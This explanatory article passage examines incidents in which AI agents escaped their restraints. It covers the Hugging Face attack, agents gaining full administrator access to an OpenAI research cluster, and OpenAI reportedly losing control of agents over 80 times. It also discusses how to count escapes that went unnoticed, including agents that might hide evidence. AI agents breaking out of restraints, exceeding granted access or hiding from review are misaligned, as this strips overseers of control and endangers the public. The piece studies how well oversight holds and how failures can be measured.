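People may have survived the Hugging Face attack partly because the agents were mostly looking for ways to pass a test. By 19 July the agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a system with worse goals could have used that access to do much more damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Amodei's warning in September that in six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, people may have only until some time between March and September 2027 to learn from such failures while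 they are still survivable.

### Attempts that nobody counted

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. KPBS reports that the state claims this is more than the company had disclosed or outsiders had discovered. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts the restraints stopped. Eighty escapes would mean the restraints held 92% of the time if agents made 1,000 serious attempts, and 99.92% of the time if they made 100,000.

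Counts of public reports have a similar problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that increase could be due to people looking harder for incidents after the Hugging Face attack.

The number of escapes that nobody noticed is harder still to estimate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. Two separate searches of the same records would also help estimate how many incidents were missed. If a company finds 80 incidents and outsiders find 40, including 20 that the company also found, the outsiders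 have found a quarter of the company's incidents. Their 40 are therefore probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 160. The two searches found 100 between them, leaving about 60 that both missed. The true number would be higher if some incidents were so well hidden that neither search was likely to find them.

Outsiders have had much less access than this would require. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the agents had first reached the internet in May.

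Even a complete count wouldn't show how quickly restraints become less reliable as the gap grows. To measure that, people would have to test the same restraint against systems of different capability, but these cases involved different restraints and systems from a single period. None of them tested a restraint that had working monitors, a quick response and no open connections, so they can't show how well one would hold against a system much further ahead of its overseers. They also can't show how the restraints of 2026 would have held against a system that was trying to hide, which might have got through the same flaws and left no evidence for a later review to find.
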